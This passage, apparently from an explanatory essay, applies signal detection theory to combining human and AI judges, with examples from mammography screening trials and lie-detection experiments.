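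A low correlation between two judges' correctness on each case doesn't prove that they have different information. If judges A and B used identical evidence and half the cases were positive, their correctness would correlate at only 0.21, because A's errors are mostly misses and B's are mostly false alarms. Researchers can avoid this problem by correlating the judges' scores instead, separately for positive and negative cases.

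Mastrianni and colleagues did this for AI programs and radiologists reading mammograms, although two of their three data sets recorded the radiologists' opinions only coarsely. Correlations were higher for women with cancer (0.40 to 0.67) than for healthy women (0.07 to 0.29). This pattern favours the "both" rule, which loses few cancers if the judges detect the same ones and removes many false alarms if they flag different healthy women. It is unfavourable for the "either" rule, which works best when the judges detect different cancers and flag the same healthy women.

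Using the Swedish data, Mastrianni and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists never saw the scans the AI rated least suspicious. They set the AI's threshold so low that it would send radiologists the scans of half the healthy women. Among women with fairly low breast density, the radiologists' recall would barely change, from 71.8% to 71.6%, while their false-alarm rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.7%. This would raise d' from 1.8 to about 2.2. The calculation assumes that radiologists would keep the same threshold, but they might lower it if they knew the AI had already removed the least suspicious scans.

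Adding a weak judge to a good one can also make detection worse. In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), two automated judges checked 720 replies for a certain behaviour. The better judge had a recall of 71.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and the published results imply about 67% and 25% for the other. Flagging a reply when either judge flagged it raised recall to 88.0% but also raised the false-alarm rate to 25.3%, so d' fell from about 3.1 to 1.8. Requiring both judges to flag it removed the better judge's two false alarms but cut recall to 50.7%. This left d' about the same and only raised the threshold. The reference labels also came from an automated judge, so some of the extra hits may reflect agreement with that judge rather than better detection.

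### When a person checks the machine's flags

In a common arrangement, a liberal machine flags cases and a person checks them. If the person can dismiss a flag and never sees the unflagged cases, the final decision follows the "both" rule: it is positive only when the machine and the person agree that it should be. This is true even though the machine seems to guard against misses and the person against false alarms.

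Suppose B is the machine and A is the checker. B misses 7 of 100 positives, and A then dismisses another 29 that B found. The pair misses about 35, more than A would miss alone. An organisation that bought B for its high recall would have a very conservative system, and B's own test results would not show this.

The checker, A, can recover some of these cases by treating B's flag as evidence. B flags positives about three times as often as negatives, so a flag triples the odds that a case is positive. If A's threshold was right for unscreened cases, and the two judges' evidence is independent, A should lower it by ln(3) / 2, or about 0.55. The pair then makes 20 misses and 5 false alarms per 100 cases of each kind, instead of the 35 and 2 it makes when A ignores the flag to stay "independent".

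Another solution is to have a third judge decide only the cases on which A and B disagree. If that judge also has a d' of 2, a neutral threshold and independent evidence, the three together miss about 7 of every 100 positives and wrongly flag about 7 of every 100 negatives, and the third judge reads only one case in three. This gives the same result as a majority vote, so it can still miss positives that most judges overlook.

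Whether people can tell which flags to dismiss is a separate question. Suppose a person and a machine judge the same cases, and whenever they agree, their shared answer is final. Campagner and colleagues proved that the pair is then more accurate than either member alone only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the decision follows the person, and the machine is right in more than half of those where it follows the machine.

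They checked this in seven sets of medical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Only three sets had final decisions that were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. In those three, the clinicians' first answers had been slightly more accurate than the AI's, and in the other four the AI's had been more accurate.

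| | Judging the risk of bleeding | Diagnosing lesions of the bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' first answers | 73% correct | 77% correct |
| AI | 83% correct | 73% correct |
| Final decisions | 78% correct | 80% correct |
| Clinicians right when they kept their own answer against the AI's | 39% of the time | 79% of the time |

For bleeding risk, clinicians improved with the AI's help but would have done better to accept all of its answers. Where the combination succeeded, some of the gain may have come from clinicians looking a second time. In the bowel study, clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, and these changes were right more often than wrong. A comparison group that looked again without advice would show how much of the gain came from the AI.

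### A trial in breast cancer screening

Mammography offers the best evidence that a human and a machine can do better together. In many European countries, two radiologists read each scan and settle disagreements by discussion or arbitration, which improves discrimination even without AI. In a Danish screening programme, recall was 63.7% for the first reader alone and 73.9% for the full procedure, with specificity almost unchanged at 97.8% and 97.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. AI programs reading alone tend to be more liberal than radiologists, with higher recall and slightly lower specificity, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging.

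The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI program could improve on two radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

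In this workflow, the AI directed the radiologists' attention to the riskiest scans. It could not call a woman back by itself, and it could not clear her either, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The workflow therefore follows neither simple rule.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

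| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| d' (calculated from these rates) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| c (calculated from these rates) | +0.66 | +0.77 |

If the AI had only made the radiologists more willing to call women back, then with a d' of 2.8, raising recall to 80.5% would have raised the false-alarm rate from 1.5% to about 2.6%, or 11 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The false-alarm rate stayed at 1.5%, so discrimination improved. A gap in recall this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

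The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and it did.

The two results also make recall hard to interpret. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Unless chance explains the gap, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may have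 saved lives. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis in medicine's narrower sense, which inflate recall. Longer follow-up could help separate the two.

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which would be valuable even if recall had not changed. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores, the marks or the choice of which scans got a second reader. Miranda Gómez notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

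Other ways of including an AI have given smaller gains. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, found about 4% more cancers when an AI replaced one of the two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also tried the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged them. This is the "either" rule followed by a human check, so the conference could still dismiss a cancer that only the AI had flagged.

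### People who override an AI lie detector

Lie detection gives the opposite result. People tend to believe what they hear and can barely tell lies from truths, so they add little to a machine that can, and letting them overrule it can make the final judgments much less accurate.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people read short statements about events such as car accidents, along with the verdict of an AI lie detector. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be correct 89% of the time for some people and 54% for others. Each verdict was a position on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and people answered on the same scale.

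With the better AI, the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for people's answers and 0.90 for the AI's own verdicts. These figures measure how well lies were ranked above truths, not the share of correct answers, although a news article, Setionago's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (2026), calls them detection rates. In the bell-curve model, d' was about 1.8 for the AI and 1.0 for people, so people ranked the statements less accurately than the AI had, in addition to raising the threshold for an accusation.

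On average, people moved the better AI's ratings 17 points towards truth on the 100-point scale when it alleged a lie, but only 3 points towards lie when it judged someone truthful. They also moved furthest from its most confident accusations. The researchers interpret this as resistance to confident accusations, perhaps because falsely calling someone a liar has social consequences. At least part of it has a simpler explanation, because someone who ignored the AI and always answered "probably true" would also end up furthest from its most confident accusations, which are at the far end of the scale. Also, nobody was paid for accuracy, and no real person suffered if accused.

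Other studies find different reactions to an AI's advice. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people rejected even accurate advice more often when the AI expressed low confidence. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes experts who accepted unduly harsh decisions more often when they believed an AI had made them. So a human checker doesn't always soften a machine's verdicts.

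von Schenk and colleagues, a team that includes Nils Köbis, ran a lie-detection experiment with real stakes. They had 2,040 people each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans. Judges knew that half the statements were lies, earned £0.50 for a correct answer and could cost the writer a bonus by accusing them. The AI was a real classifier trained on similar statements. The recall and false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and accusation rates.

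| | Statements called lies | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People always shown the AI's verdict | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| People who could buy the verdict for £0.05 | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| AI alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

The AI was liberal and the people were conservative. People who saw the AI's verdict caught 37% of lies, but they still did worse than the AI alone. They would have caught about 13% if they had accused someone only when the AI and their own unaided judgement agreed that the person was lying, so the advice changed their minds. They accepted 87% of its verdicts of truth and only 40% of its accusations.

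Only 31% of those offered the AI's verdict bought it, but when the AI judged a statement to be a lie, they agreed 85% of the time, and they called 58% of all statements lies. To check whether suspicious people were simply more likely to buy, the researchers let another group ask for the verdict, then told them it was unavailable. This group called only 28% of statements lies, so most of the increase came from the advice. Buyers had in effect adopted the AI's low threshold for calling a statement a lie along with its better evidence.

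People would make more accusations if more of them used such a tool. *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that if 90% of people used the AI, they would call more than half of statements lies. That estimate applies to a set in which half the statements are lies. If only a tenth were lies and the AI kept the same error rates, about five in six of its accusations would be false.
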